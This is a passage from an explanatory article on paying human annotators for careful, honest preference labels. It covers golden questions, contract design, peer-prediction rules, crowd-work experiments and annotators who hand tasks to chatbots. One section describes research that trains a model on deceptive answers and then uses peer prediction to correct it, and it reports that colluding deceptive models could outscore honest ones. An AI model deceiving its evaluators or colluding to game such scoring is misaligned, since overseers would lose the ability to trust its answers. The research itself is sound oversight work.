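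The formula also assumes that an annotator who reads an item carefully the first time will do so the second time. If she instead decides afresh each time, and is careful 60% of the time, she will read only 36% of the repeated items carefully both times, and the company will estimate her effort at 36%. The company could still rank annotators correctly, but it would underestimate the effort of nearly all of them.

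### Planting questions with known answers

A *golden question* is an item with a known answer, mixed in with the ordinary ones. It works like an expert check on a pair that careful people almost always agree on. If 99% of them would pick A, and the answer key says A, then c is 0.98. One golden question then gives as much information about effort as one repeated item does when δ is 0.02, without requiring the annotator's preferences to stay the same from one day to the next.

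*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, gives two criteria for choosing these questions. The answer should be nearly certain, because a pair that splits careful annotators evenly can't show who is guessing. The questions should also have the same format as the ordinary items and come from the same pool. Otherwise, annotators could spot the golden questions, answer them carefully and rush the rest.

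Liu and colleagues find golden questions by running a reward model over the unlabelled pairs and keeping those on which it is most confident. Experts can then remove any bad ones. On most of the six preference datasets they tested, the model's choice matched the recorded one more than 90% of the time for the tenth of pairs where it was most confident. They recommend a few tens of golden questions, or up to a hundred, because annotators can more easily defeat a small set, for instance by sharing the answers.

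They also ran an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific. Each annotator saw nine pairs of responses and chose the safer one in each. Two of the nine were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 annotators, the golden questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular response, a common attention check in surveys.

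| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, passed both | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like an ordinary item | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Annotators who passed were more accurate on the remaining pairs in both groups, which is good evidence that golden questions help identify better annotators. The evidence that disguised questions work better than instructions is weak. The accuracy gap between annotators who passed and those who failed was 11 points with disguised questions and 7 with instructions, and that difference could easily be chance with so few people judging seven pairs each. One instruction also told annotators to choose a response that encouraged humiliating an ex online, although the task was to choose the safer response. Someone who judged that pair well but overlooked the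 instruction would have failed the check.

The experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn it. It also measured accuracy only on pairs with fairly clear answers. Liu and colleagues had little choice, since accuracy has no obvious meaning for close calls, but those are where a company most needs help.

Golden questions have the same limitation in everyday use. In the model, a careless annotator chooses at random. A real annotator who skims may still notice that one response explains how to smuggle weapons and the other advises against it. She would pass the golden questions, then guess when two decent answers differ on a point of law. This can't happen in the model because each annotator is assumed to take the same care over every item.

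The choice of questions can also be circular. A reward model learns from earlier annotators, so a company that uses it to write the answer key may mistake disagreement with those annotators for carelessness. Expert review reduces this risk but brings back some of the cost.

The next table compares the three checks, using the earlier examples for the expert and δ. It assumes golden questions on which 99% of careful people agree.

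| Annotator | Agrees with the expert | Agrees with herself | Gets golden questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful on every item | 80% | 99% | 99% |
| Careful on four items in five | 74% | 89% | 89% |
| Guesses every time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer answer | As often as the expert picks the longer answer | 100% | As often as the longer answer is right |

The annotator in the last row gets a perfect score for self-consistency without reading a word. The company can catch her with golden questions, but only if it includes enough that have a short correct answer.

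### A bonus or a sliding scale?

The company now has to turn its measurements into pay. Liu and colleagues model this as a game. First, the company announces how pay will depend on the results of n checked items. The annotator then decides whether to take the job and chooses η, knowing that more care takes more effort. Finally, the company sees the n results, but never η, and pays her according to the rule it announced.

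If the company could see effort, it would ask for the η it wanted and offer a fixed sum that made the job just worth taking. Because it can't, it has to base pay on the checks, whose results depend partly on luck. Liu and colleagues assume that annotators dislike uncertain pay, so the company has to offer more on average to make up for the risk. This extra cost separates the company from the ideal in which effort is visible. It grows roughly in proportion to the variance of pay, the square of its typical distance from the average. If annotators didn't mind risk, the company could reach the ideal by checking a single item.

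Suppose an annotator could earn $1,000 a week elsewhere, and judging a share η of her items carefully costs her the equivalent of $200 × η² in tiredness. The company wants her to be careful 90% of the time, which costs her $162. If it could see her effort, it would pay her $1,162. Because it can't, it gives her 100 items twice, and with δ at 0.02 she can expect to give the same answer both times on about 94 of them.

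Under a *linear contract*, pay rises steadily with measured quality. The company could offer $471 plus $7.35 for each percentage point of her match rate. She would then choose to be careful 90% of the time, because beyond that level the increase in her expected pay would no longer make up for the extra effort. Her pay would average $1,162, and luck would typically move it up or down by $17.

Under a *binary contract*, she gets a bonus on top of her base pay if she reaches a threshold. The company could get the same effort for the same average pay by offering $962 plus a $207 bonus for at least 90 matches out of 100. But about 3% of the time she would miss the bonus through bad luck, and the typical swing in her pay would be $38.

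With 400 repeated items, the binary contract would need a threshold of 366 matches and a bonus of $229. Compared with 100 items, the typical swing in her pay roughly halves under the linear contract but falls by less than a third under the binary one:

| Repeated items | Typical swing in pay, linear contract | Typical swing in pay, binary contract |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $17 | $38 |
| 400 | $9 | $27 |

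These sums ignore the annotator's dislike of risk when working out how much care she takes, but they follow the same pattern as the general result. Liu and colleagues prove that the company's loss, compared with the ideal, shrinks in proportion to

- 1/(In) under the best linear contract
- 1/√(In log n) under the best binary contract

Here I is the *Fisher information*, a measure of how much one checked item reveals about effort. For these checks it equals c²/(1 − c²η²), except that 1 − δ replaces c for self-consistency. Checking 400 items instead of 100 cuts the loss to a quarter under a linear contract but only to roughly half under a binary one. Liu and colleagues also prove that no contract can improve on the 1/(In) rate.

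The binary contract does worse because the annotator adjusts her effort to its threshold. With more checked items, her match rate becomes more predictable, so she can relax until she is only just above the threshold. To keep her careful 90% of the time, the company has to raise the threshold closer to her match rate, from 90% of repeated items to 91.5% in the example, and she still risks missing it through bad luck. A linear contract pays the same for every extra match, so she has no threshold to aim for, and good and bad luck largely cancel out over many items.

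In their golden-question paper, Liu and colleagues extend the binary result to other measures of quality, such as scores for answers that annotators write themselves. They contrast the result with ordinary statistical testing, where errors fall exponentially as the sample grows. An annotator can adjust her effort to the test, whereas a batch of steel doesn't get weaker because the inspector has become more accurate.

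A better check also reduces the loss. At 90% care, a repeated item has a Fisher information of 4.3 when δ is 0.02, while an expert-checked item has 0.51 when c is 0.6. The company would therefore need about eight and a half times as many expert-checked items as repeated items to do equally well. With only 100 expert-checked items, it would have to offer $238 plus $12 a point, and the annotator's pay would typically vary by about $50.

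The proofs show how fast the loss shrinks, but not whether it is large enough to matter. In one of the simulations in Liu and colleagues, the linear contract's loss with 100 checked items works out to about 0.04% of the company's ideal payoff. If real losses are that small, a company with a good check has little reason to worry about the contract's shape. A bonus also has an advantage that the rates don't measure. According to the golden-question paper, it keeps effort within a known distance of a standard, which a linear contract does not guarantee.

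Liu and colleagues proved the rates and confirmed them in simulations, but they didn't test the contracts with annotators. The Prolific experiment offered everyone the same kind of bonus, so it doesn't show whether a sliding scale would have worked better.

### When effort comes in steps

Liu and colleagues let the annotator choose any level of effort between zero and one. If she has only a few levels to choose from, the binary contract becomes better. Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii had proved this in 2023 and left the continuous case open.

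Suppose an annotator can only read everything, read half or read nothing. She can no longer save a little effort by slipping from 92% to 90%. The least she can cut back is to read half, which would lower her match rate from 99% to about 75%. If the bonus requires 90 matches out of 100, she will almost certainly get it by reading everything and miss it by reading half. Each extra checked item makes a wrong bonus decision less likely by a roughly constant factor, so the risk in her pay shrinks exponentially. Under a linear contract, her pay would still vary with every chance mismatch, and the loss from that risk would shrink only in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checked items.

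The loss shrinks at this faster rate, but the best outcome the company can approach is worse. If the best level of effort for the company is 94%, and the annotator can choose only 50% or 100%, even perfect monitoring won't get the company that level of effort.

Liu and colleagues consider a continuous choice more natural, and they are probably right about an annotator deciding how closely to read. Other decisions are closer to a choice between two levels, such as whether to do the work or give it to a chatbot. The chatbot's answers may well pass a consistency check.

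### Being consistent without being careful

The theory holds only if careless judgments are random, and there is evidence that inconsistent ones aren't. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that people's inconsistencies tended in particular directions in two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

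Random answers would mostly narrow a majority, so removing them should usually widen it rather than reverse it. Some reversals could still happen by chance where few people rated a prompt. The inconsistent annotators may also have held different views from the rest, in which case filtering them out changes whose views remain as well as how carefully the remaining ratings were made.

The model's assumption that careless annotators guess at random matters even more once pay depends on the consistency check. Under that assumption, an annotator can raise her match rate only by being careful more often. In practice, she could match herself every time by following a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer answer or the one with bullet points. Swapping the order of the answers on the second showing would catch someone who always clicks on the left, but not someone who chooses by length.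 A bonus for consistency could therefore replace random errors with systematic ones, which do more damage.

Such a bonus could also make annotators less honest. An annotator who sees on a second reading that answer B relied on a foreign law will lose money if she changes her choice, so she has a reason to stick to her first choice if she remembers it.

Preferences are likely to be least stable on the questions where developers most want human judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave almost unrelated answers. They acknowledge that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes easier than having an opinion on policy, and that preferences are probably stable when one response is clearly better. They expect preferences to be less stable in judgments about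 political neutrality, emotional support or controversial advice.

They also point out that no consistency check can detect when annotators interpret the same word differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third may want advice she can act on. All three could repeat their choices perfectly while answering different questions. To find the difference, the company would have to ask them what they thought the word meant, or look for patterns in how groups of annotators respond.

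The contract results also require the annotator to understand the contract. She has to know how her match rate depends on her effort and choose the level of effort that suits her best. The proofreaders in the earlier experiments didn't have this kind of knowledge and could only guess roughly what the buyer would accept. An annotator who doesn't know how many repeated items to expect, or how often careful people change their minds, can't make the calculation in the model and may simply respond to the prospect of a check instead.

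The company faces a similar difficulty, since it doesn't know how much annotators dislike effort or risk. Liu and colleagues suggest it could learn by trying different contracts. They simulated a program that chose among 30 combinations of bonus and threshold, checking 100 repeated items each time. Over the last 200 of 1,500 rounds, it achieved 99.6% of the value of the best combination. A simpler program that tried each combination once and then kept whichever appeared best achieved 88.6%. But with one pay review a week, 1,500 rounds would take almost 29 years for a single annotator. To learn faster, the company would have to pool results from many annotators and assume they all respond to money the same way.

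## Can comparing people's answers make honesty pay?

A company can check an annotator's answers against an expert's, an answer key or her own earlier choices. Without any of these, it can still pay her based on how her answers compare with other people's. Economists call such payment rules *peer prediction*. They are designed so that an annotator earns the most when she reads both responses carefully and reports what she really thinks.

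The obvious rule, paying annotators when they agree, can reward them more for not reading than for honest work. Suppose two annotators judge the same pair of responses, and each gets a dollar if they make the same choice. Response A is better in 60% of pairs, and an honest, careful annotator picks the better response 90% of the time. Two such annotators are both right on 81% of pairs and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% and each earn an average of 82 cents a pair. Two annotators who answer "A" every time without reading each earn the full dollar, although they are right on only 60% of pairs.

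That arrangement is also stable. If everyone else answers "A", an annotator who starts reading the responses gains nothing and loses money on the pairs where she prefers B. Game theorists call this a *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which nobody can earn more by changing only her own behaviour. This equilibrium is uninformative because the answers don't depend on the responses.

Shuffling the order of the responses would stop annotators from coordinating on "A", but they could all choose the longer response instead. Shuffling also wouldn't stop them from coordinating on a label such as "harmful" or "harmless", because the label means the same thing in any order.

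Paying for agreement also discourages people from reporting what few others know. The ESP Game rewarded two players for giving an image the same label. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment rules, Lehmann (2024) gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx. She does better by typing "lynx", because her partner probably can't identify the species. Similarly, a company that paid lawyers for agreement would discourage them from reporting the specialised knowledge it hired them for.

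### Paying for a good forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed the first rule called peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. They treat each person's report as a forecast of someone else's report and pay the person according to how accurate the forecast is.

In their example, buyers rate a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product satisfies 85% of buyers and a bad one satisfies 45%. A dissatisfied buyer should conclude that the product is probably bad, but that the next buyer still has a 54% chance of being satisfied. If she is paid for matching the next buyer's report, she will therefore say she was satisfied.

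Under peer prediction, the company turns a buyer's report into a forecast. The forecast gives the next buyer a 71% chance of being satisfied if she reports a good experience, and a 54% chance if she reports a bad one. When the next buyer's report comes in, her score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to that report. A dissatisfied buyer can expect a score of −0.69 if she tells the truth and −0.75 if she lies. If scores are paid in dollars, the company can add $1.25 to each one so that no buyer ever owes it money. The dissatisfied buyer then earns 56 cents on average for honesty and 50 cents for lying.

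She only has to trust the company to do this arithmetic properly and believe that the next buyer will be honest.

The uninformative equilibrium still exists, though. If every buyer claims to be satisfied, every forecast puts the chance of a satisfied report at 71%, although that report is certain. Everyone then earns 91 cents, compared with an average of 62 cents when everyone is honest.

The company also has to know how common good products are and how often good and bad products satisfy people, and the buyers have to share its beliefs. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these figures from past ratings. If buyers may have different beliefs, the company can ask them what they believe, preferably before they try the product. A chatbot developer would find it harder to get these figures than a shop would, because it is relying on the annotators to find out how many people prefer each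 kind of response.

### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, also from 2004, gets the missing figures from the annotators. Each person answers two questions: which response she prefers, and what share of the others will prefer each one. She earns money for an accurate prediction, and also for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. The second part of her score is

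ln(actual share giving her answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric one. Suppose 100 tenants compare a blunt response, A, with a more cautious one, B. They predict on average that 20% will choose B, but 30% do. Everyone who chose B scores ln(30/20), or 0.41. Everyone who chose A scores ln(70/80), or −0.13.

The rule works because people treat their own opinion as evidence about others. Someone who prefers B knows of at least one person who does, so she should expect B to be a little more popular than A's supporters think. She therefore thinks that the group's average prediction for B is too low and that B is the answer most likely to be surprisingly common. A supporter of A can reason the same way about A.

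This holds only if people start from the same beliefs and differ only in their own opinions. Lehmann notes that data from forecasting studies show people often start from very different beliefs. Lehmann also notes that groups can still collude without losing money. The original version also needs many people per question. If someone predicts that one person in 16 will choose B, the company needs at least 16 answers to check the prediction, while two or three annotators per pair would be more affordable. Later versions work with two or three people, but in at least one of them everyone can earn the maximum by giving the same answer.

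### Subtracting the agreement that comes from habit

If two people agree on a single question, their agreement doesn't show whether they both read the responses or both always say "A". *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) addresses this by using several questions. Its rule pays an annotator for agreeing with a second annotator on a pair of responses they both judged, then subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given how often each of them says "A" on other pairs.

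In the earlier example, two careful annotators agree on a shared pair with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Each of them says "A" on 58% of pairs: 90% of the pairs where A is better, and 10% of those where B is. If the company compares one annotator's answer on one pair with the other's answer on a different pair, they match with probability

0.58 × 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.42 = 0.513

The payment is the difference, 0.307. Two annotators who always say "A" agree on every shared pair, but their answers to unrelated questions also always match, so the difference is zero and they earn nothing.

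| What both annotators do | Match on the same pair | Match on different pairs | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully and report honestly | 0.82 | 0.513 | 0.307 |
| Always say "A" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Say "A" at random 60% of the time | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 |

If the other annotators are careful and honest, an annotator's average payment rises linearly with the share of pairs she reads carefully. Reading half the pairs and guessing on the rest earns her an average of 0.154 points per pair. If she values the effort of reading a pair carefully at 20 cents, the company has to pay more than 65 cents per point to make it worthwhile.

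Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium under this rule and that no other equilibrium pays better. In one other equilibrium, which pays equally well, everyone reads carefully and then reports the opposite of what they think, but Dasgupta and Ghosh consider this unnatural and unlikely.

They also prove that a few reliable annotators can rule out the equilibrium in which everyone guesses. An annotator can earn something by reading if there is any chance that the company will compare her with someone trustworthy, and the company doesn't need to know who the trustworthy people are. This could get expensive, because if only one comparison in a hundred involves a trustworthy annotator and everyone else guesses, careful reading earns 0.003 points a pair. To make up for 20 cents' worth of effort, the company would have to offer $65 a point, and it would then pay $20 a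 pair once everyone is honest.

A similar problem arises when one answer is much more common than the rest. If 95% of responses are harmless, two careful annotators will mostly agree anyway, and their average payment falls from 0.307 to 0.061.

The proof assumes that annotators report what they saw, reverse it or ignore it. It doesn't cover annotators who rely on some other feature of the responses, which is the shortcut developers have most reason to fear. Suppose both annotators always choose the longer response, and A is longer half the time. They agree on every shared pair and on half of the unrelated ones, so they earn 0.50, well above the 0.307 for honest work. Annotators who all ask the same chatbot could have the same advantage.

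*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that, under several rules in this family, everyone can earn more by reporting a shared, easily observed cue than by reporting a careful but imperfect judgment. When these peer-prediction rules are combined with checks against the truth, making honesty the best-paid option for everyone takes at least as much checking as it does with the checks alone.

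These guarantees all concern average pay, so they may fail if the company pays a bonus only for scores above a threshold, or if annotators dislike risk. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) therefore propose a stricter standard, that honesty should give a person at least as good a chance of reaching any target score as any other strategy would. They found that no existing rule naturally meets this standard without strong assumptions, and designed one that does for questions with two possible answers.

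*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Yu, 2026) extends the idea to rankings. If two annotators each rank four responses, there are six pairs to compare, and rankings that agree on five pairs and disagree on one score (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Yu tested the rule on simulated rankings and an existing dataset of people's sushi preferences, without paying anyone.

### When an honest annotator has unusual tastes

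Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that each question has a true answer, and that anyone who tries will find it more than half the time. These assumptions are reasonable for spotting obscene pictures, but not for judging which of two responses sounds less condescending.

The rule can reward lying when an annotator reads as carefully as the others but has the opposite taste, finding a response patronising where they find it warm and friendly. Suppose she agrees with another annotator on only 18% of shared pairs, while their answers on unrelated pairs match 48.7% of the time. Her average payment for honest answers is 0.18 − 0.487, or −0.307. She would average zero by guessing, and 0.307 by working out what she thinks and reporting the reverse.

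She would lose less if other annotators shared her taste, but she would still lose. If 20% share it and the company matches people at random, each of them loses 0.184 per pair on average, and each member of the majority earns 0.184. The company could add a constant to keep everyone's pay positive, but the minority would still earn less for the same work. Some of them would probably conform and others would leave, and in either case the reward model would learn that nearly everyone likes the friendly response.

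Annotators rarely have completely opposite tastes. More often, an annotator agrees with her colleagues about most things and knows of a few where she doesn't. Suppose she has noticed that the lawyers in the pool like citations. Her overall pay may be fine, but when only one response in a pair has citations, she can expect to earn more by choosing it, whatever she thinks of it. Honesty pays on a given pair only if preferring B makes her think others are more likely than usual to say "B" there.

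Miller and colleagues anticipated this problem and recommend that the company model the different types of rater when tastes differ systematically. If an action fan dislikes a romantic comedy, the company learns little about what comedy fans will think, and the forecast should reflect that. The company could infer each person's type from her past ratings, but only if those ratings were honest. A company that already knew which tastes its annotators had and how common they were would also have less need for their feedback.

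The Bayesian truth serum is fairer to minorities because it rewards an answer for being more common than predicted, rather than for being common. The 30 tenants who chose the cautious response outscored the 70 who didn't. But if everyone already knows exactly how many people prefer each response, neither answer is more common than predicted, so both score zero.

Yu's rule for rankings doesn't solve the problem. The proof covers standard statistical models in which people's rankings vary around a shared order. Someone who sincerely holds the reverse order would score badly.

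Even a perfect rule could only draw out opinions that people have. Ghafouri and colleagues place annotators' responses on a spectrum from genuine preferences to "non-attitudes", answers that people give without holding any opinion. If careful people's answers to a question match no more often than they would by chance, they earn nothing on average under the multi-task rule, just like someone who guesses. People who want to steer the model have a separate reason to misreport, which the theory generally leaves out by assuming that annotators don't care what happens to their answers.

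### What people did when their pay depended on others

Shaw, Horton and Chen tested the widest range of incentives in their 2011 experiment, in which Mechanical Turk workers answered questions about the content of a website. Seven of their schemes were social:

- ranking workers in a tournament
- warning them that the researchers would be watching
- appealing to norms of good work
- appealing to solidarity
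- making the researchers seem more human
- expressing trust
- asking questions that brought norms to mind

The other seven were financial:

- a reward for accuracy
- a reward for agreeing with other workers
- a penalty for inaccuracy
- a penalty for disagreeing with other workers
- a promise of future work
- a bet on one's own answers
- the Bayesian truth serum

Only the truth serum and the penalty for disagreement clearly improved accuracy. Both made workers think about what others would say while money was at stake. The penalty is a version of the naive rule that rewards everyone for answering "A", but it still improved accuracy, presumably because workers who answered once and couldn't talk to each other had no better way to agree than to look for the right answer. The reward for agreement gave them much the same incentive without a clear benefit, so the penalty's better result may be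 due to a dislike of losses or to chance.

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues gave people a much better chance to coordinate. Groups of three or four Mechanical Turk workers played children collecting sweets on Halloween. In each round, the group visited one of two kinds of house, and each player secretly received M&M's or gummy bears. A clown then asked each player which she had got and paid her based on her claim and the others'. The players couldn't talk, but they played 20 or 30 rounds together and saw a summary of what the others had claimed. Each player earned a dollar plus her average payment per round.

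| Payment rule | Average if all are honest | If all make the same claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pays, M&M's most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% of games ended with everyone claiming M&M's, up from 8% |
| Matching pays the same for both sweets | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% of games ended with everyone claiming gummy bears |
| Unanimous claims pay well but are unstable | $0.90 | $0.80 | No game ended with everyone honest |
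| Unanimous claims pay little | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game ended with everyone honest |
| Flat pay, playing alone | $0.90 | – | Two-thirds of players were honest in every round |

People quickly found the uninformative equilibria. When both sweets paid the same, they settled on claiming gummy bears, which were slightly more common, and several explained afterwards that they had done so on purpose. The third and fourth rules stopped most groups from making unanimous claims but didn't make people honest. Under the third rule, more than half the players made claims that were close to random.

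*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) responds to results like these with payments that make every other equilibrium pay less than the honest one. Gao and colleagues' fourth rule made only unanimous claims pay less than honesty, so it didn't fully test the idea. But it is discouraging that players passed up an honest arrangement that paid more than three times as much as a unanimous one.

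The experiment's design favoured flat pay. Reporting the sweet took no effort, so players on flat pay had no reason to lie, whereas an annotator on flat pay can save several minutes by answering without reading. Gao and colleagues also told players they were free to claim either sweet, and used neutral words in place of "lying". The players on flat pay saw nobody else's claims, which may account for some of their honesty.

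Annotators would find it harder to coordinate if the company gave them a different partner for each pair of responses and never showed them their partners' answers. But they could still talk in online forums, and a rule like "choose the longer one" is easy to share. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) cites a 2014 study in which uninformative equilibria didn't seem to be a problem.

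Results outside such games are modestly positive. Lehmann describes two trials of a related rule, one with students grading each other's work and one with online workers reporting on themselves. Both found a small but statistically significant improvement in data quality. In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) ran a public opinion platform on which peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes.

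### Do people have to understand the rule?

Few annotators could work out their best strategy from the truth serum's logarithmic formula. Prelec suggested not explaining it, and instead assuring people that they will earn most by telling the truth. Lehmann calls this the *intimidation method* and points out that most supposed tests of the truth serum, including Shaw, Horton and Chen's, really test the assurance.

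Assuring people that honesty will maximise their score works quite well. In a 2013 study by Weaver and Prelec, people said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Some earned extra for each name they claimed to recognise, and they claimed to recognise more of the invented ones. The assurance removed almost all of this effect. In another of their experiments, people who actually donated money gave 44% of their earnings, while people asked what they would donate said 77%. With the assurance, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%.

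It has worked less well elsewhere. When Barrage and Lee asked students in 2010 how they would vote on a donation, 81% said they would support it, compared with 40% who did when the vote was real. The assurance lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%.

In these cases, the formula behind the promise that honesty maximises pay hardly matters, since people would behave the same way if the company paid them at random. This makes the promise easy to use, but risky for a company that employs the same annotators for months. Honesty maximises pay only if the other annotators are honest and the theory's assumptions hold, and in at least one study honest answers didn't earn the most. An annotator with unusual tastes would notice that the promise was false for her, and might then doubt the company's other instructions too.

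There is some evidence that the payments themselves can work. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people received no assurance but saw their scores after each answer, and they claimed to recognise fewer invented names as they went on. Frank and colleagues found in 2017 that live scores added little once people had received the assurance.

Baillon, Peker and van der Zee explained the rule most fully. They asked people to work out which of two boxes of marbles had been selected. People could draw marbles from the selected box as evidence, but had to do an unpaid chore for each draw. One group bet on what other people would answer. The researchers explained the payments to them in full, without hinting that honesty was the best policy. This group did more chores than people on flat pay, but fewer than a group that bet on the right answer itself. In a second study, people who bet on others'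 answers said they understood their task less well than other participants did. In a separate experiment, a very similar rule had no effect on honesty.

The multi-task rule is easier to explain than most. A company could tell annotators that they earn money for agreeing with a colleague about the same pair, minus whatever they would agree on by habit. An experiment with real comparisons could test whether this makes annotators read more carefully, by paying some under the rule and others a flat rate with the same average pay.

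### Peer prediction between language models

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. All the participants are models, so no human annotator was paid this way.

Two models answer a question, and a third, called the expert, estimates how likely the second model's answer is before and after seeing the first model's answer. The first model's score is

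ln P(second answer, given the first) − ln P(second answer)

If one participant's answer triples the probability an expert assigns to a second participant's answer, the first participant scores ln 3, or about 1.10. An honest, informative answer should help the expert predict the second answer more than a misleading one would, so nobody needs to know the right answer to do the scoring.

Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, and it regained most of the lost accuracy. The expert had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model it helped correct. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to grade the answers directly worked less well.

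The method is best at catching deception when the expert is much weaker than the models it scores. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can't solve the case alone depends more on testimony, so false testimony does more damage to the juror's predictions and earns a lower score. When the expert was a strong model with 7 billion parameters, its scores were negatively correlated with whether individual answers were correct, so wrong answers tended to score higher.

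Collusion is a problem for models too. In one test with four participants, the scores favoured deceptive models when at least two were deceptive. A smaller expert performed better.

The results are weak evidence of whether peer prediction would make people honest. Training pushes a model towards whatever scores well, even if the model doesn't understand the rule, whereas a person has to hear about the rule, believe it and decide that reading is worth the effort. The models also answered questions with known solutions, which the researchers hid during scoring and used afterwards to measure accuracy.

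The differences between subjects matter more for human feedback. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 across topics in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the method does better in science and mathematics because models' prior beliefs differ less there. If they are right, human judgments of tone or tact would be among the hardest to score, for much the same reason that the multi-task rule penalises annotators with unusual tastes.

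The technique could still be useful for scoring people's written feedback. Two annotators who explain why a response is misleading will rarely use the same words, so counting matching words doesn't work. But a language model can estimate whether one explanation makes the other more likely. A company could test this on explanations that experts have already graded before making anyone's pay depend on it.

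## What happens when paid annotators let an AI answer for them?

An annotator who pastes every comparison into a chatbot can pass most of the usual checks, so the company pays for a person's judgment but gets a model's. Current evidence suggests this is rare in ordinary online research and common in tasks that suit a chatbot. Nobody has published a good measurement of how often it happens in commercial annotation.

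### Why the temptation is strong

In an invented example, a task pays $25 for comparing two long legal answers and explaining the choice. It takes 30 minutes by hand or 6 with an AI, so an annotator who uses the AI can earn $125 in half an hour instead of $25.

Suppose the company catches 2% of such answers. On average she'll submit 50 before it catches her, which takes five hours and earns $1,250. Five hours of honest work would have earned $250, so getting caught has to cost her more than the $1,000 difference. For a single answer, the sum is

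loss needed = gain per AI answer / chance of getting caught = $20 / 0.02 = $1,000

The gain is $20 rather than $25 because six minutes of honest work would have earned $5.

Refusing to pay for that one answer costs her only $25. Dropping her from the project costs her more, but how much depends on what other work she can get. If her next-best job pays $30 an hour, she loses $20 for each hour she would have worked honestly on the project, so her total loss reaches $1,000 only if the project had another 50 hours to run. Better detection works as well as a bigger penalty. If the company caught 20% of AI answers, a loss of $100 would be enough.

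Under hourly pay, AI no longer multiplies an annotator's income, because six minutes of work at $50 an hour earns $5 however she does it. But she can still claim the full 30 minutes and rest for 24 of them. If that rest is worth $15 an hour to her, she gains $6 an answer, and the loss needed to deter her falls to $300. If she spends the 24 minutes on a second job at $50 an hour, the loss needed goes back up to $1,000. Time tracking makes this harder, but a company that expects everyone to match its fastest annotators gives the slower ones a different reason to use AI.

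### How common it is

In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to summarise a medical abstract (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They trained a classifier on summaries written by people before ChatGPT existed and on summaries by ChatGPT, and it correctly classified about 99% of the summaries held back for testing. Of the 46 new summaries, it labelled 33% as AI-written with a strict threshold and 46% with a looser one. With so few summaries, the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 20% to 61%. The researchers had also chosen a task that is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot.

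The next month, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gave the same kind of task to 168 people on Prolific and again estimated that about a third used AI (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023).

More recent figures vary widely. In summer 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy and recorded what people copied and pasted. They suspected 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk of using AI, counting anyone who both copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted to using AI. They couldn't verify who had used AI, so their method's error rate is unknown. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few people may have been running many accounts.

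The best and newest measurement comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly agreed to share their chat histories and work records, so the researchers could see what they had asked ChatGPT during each of 712,930 submissions. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1% of the submissions, and the rate didn't rise over more than three years.

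A language model classified the chats, and its labels matched a human checker's on 88 of 100 sampled submissions that overlapped with ChatGPT use. Even if every such disagreement were a missed case, the overall rate would be only about 1.2%. A bigger source of missed cases could be other AI services, which three-quarters of these workers also used and whose records the researchers didn't have. But people who use ChatGPT every week probably use it for studies more than other workers do, so the rate may be too high for workers in general.

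About 68% of the 408 workers had used ChatGPT on at least one submission, but 21 of them accounted for 64% of all assisted submissions. This helps explain why surveys that ask whether people have *ever* used AI produce much higher numbers than counts of affected answers.

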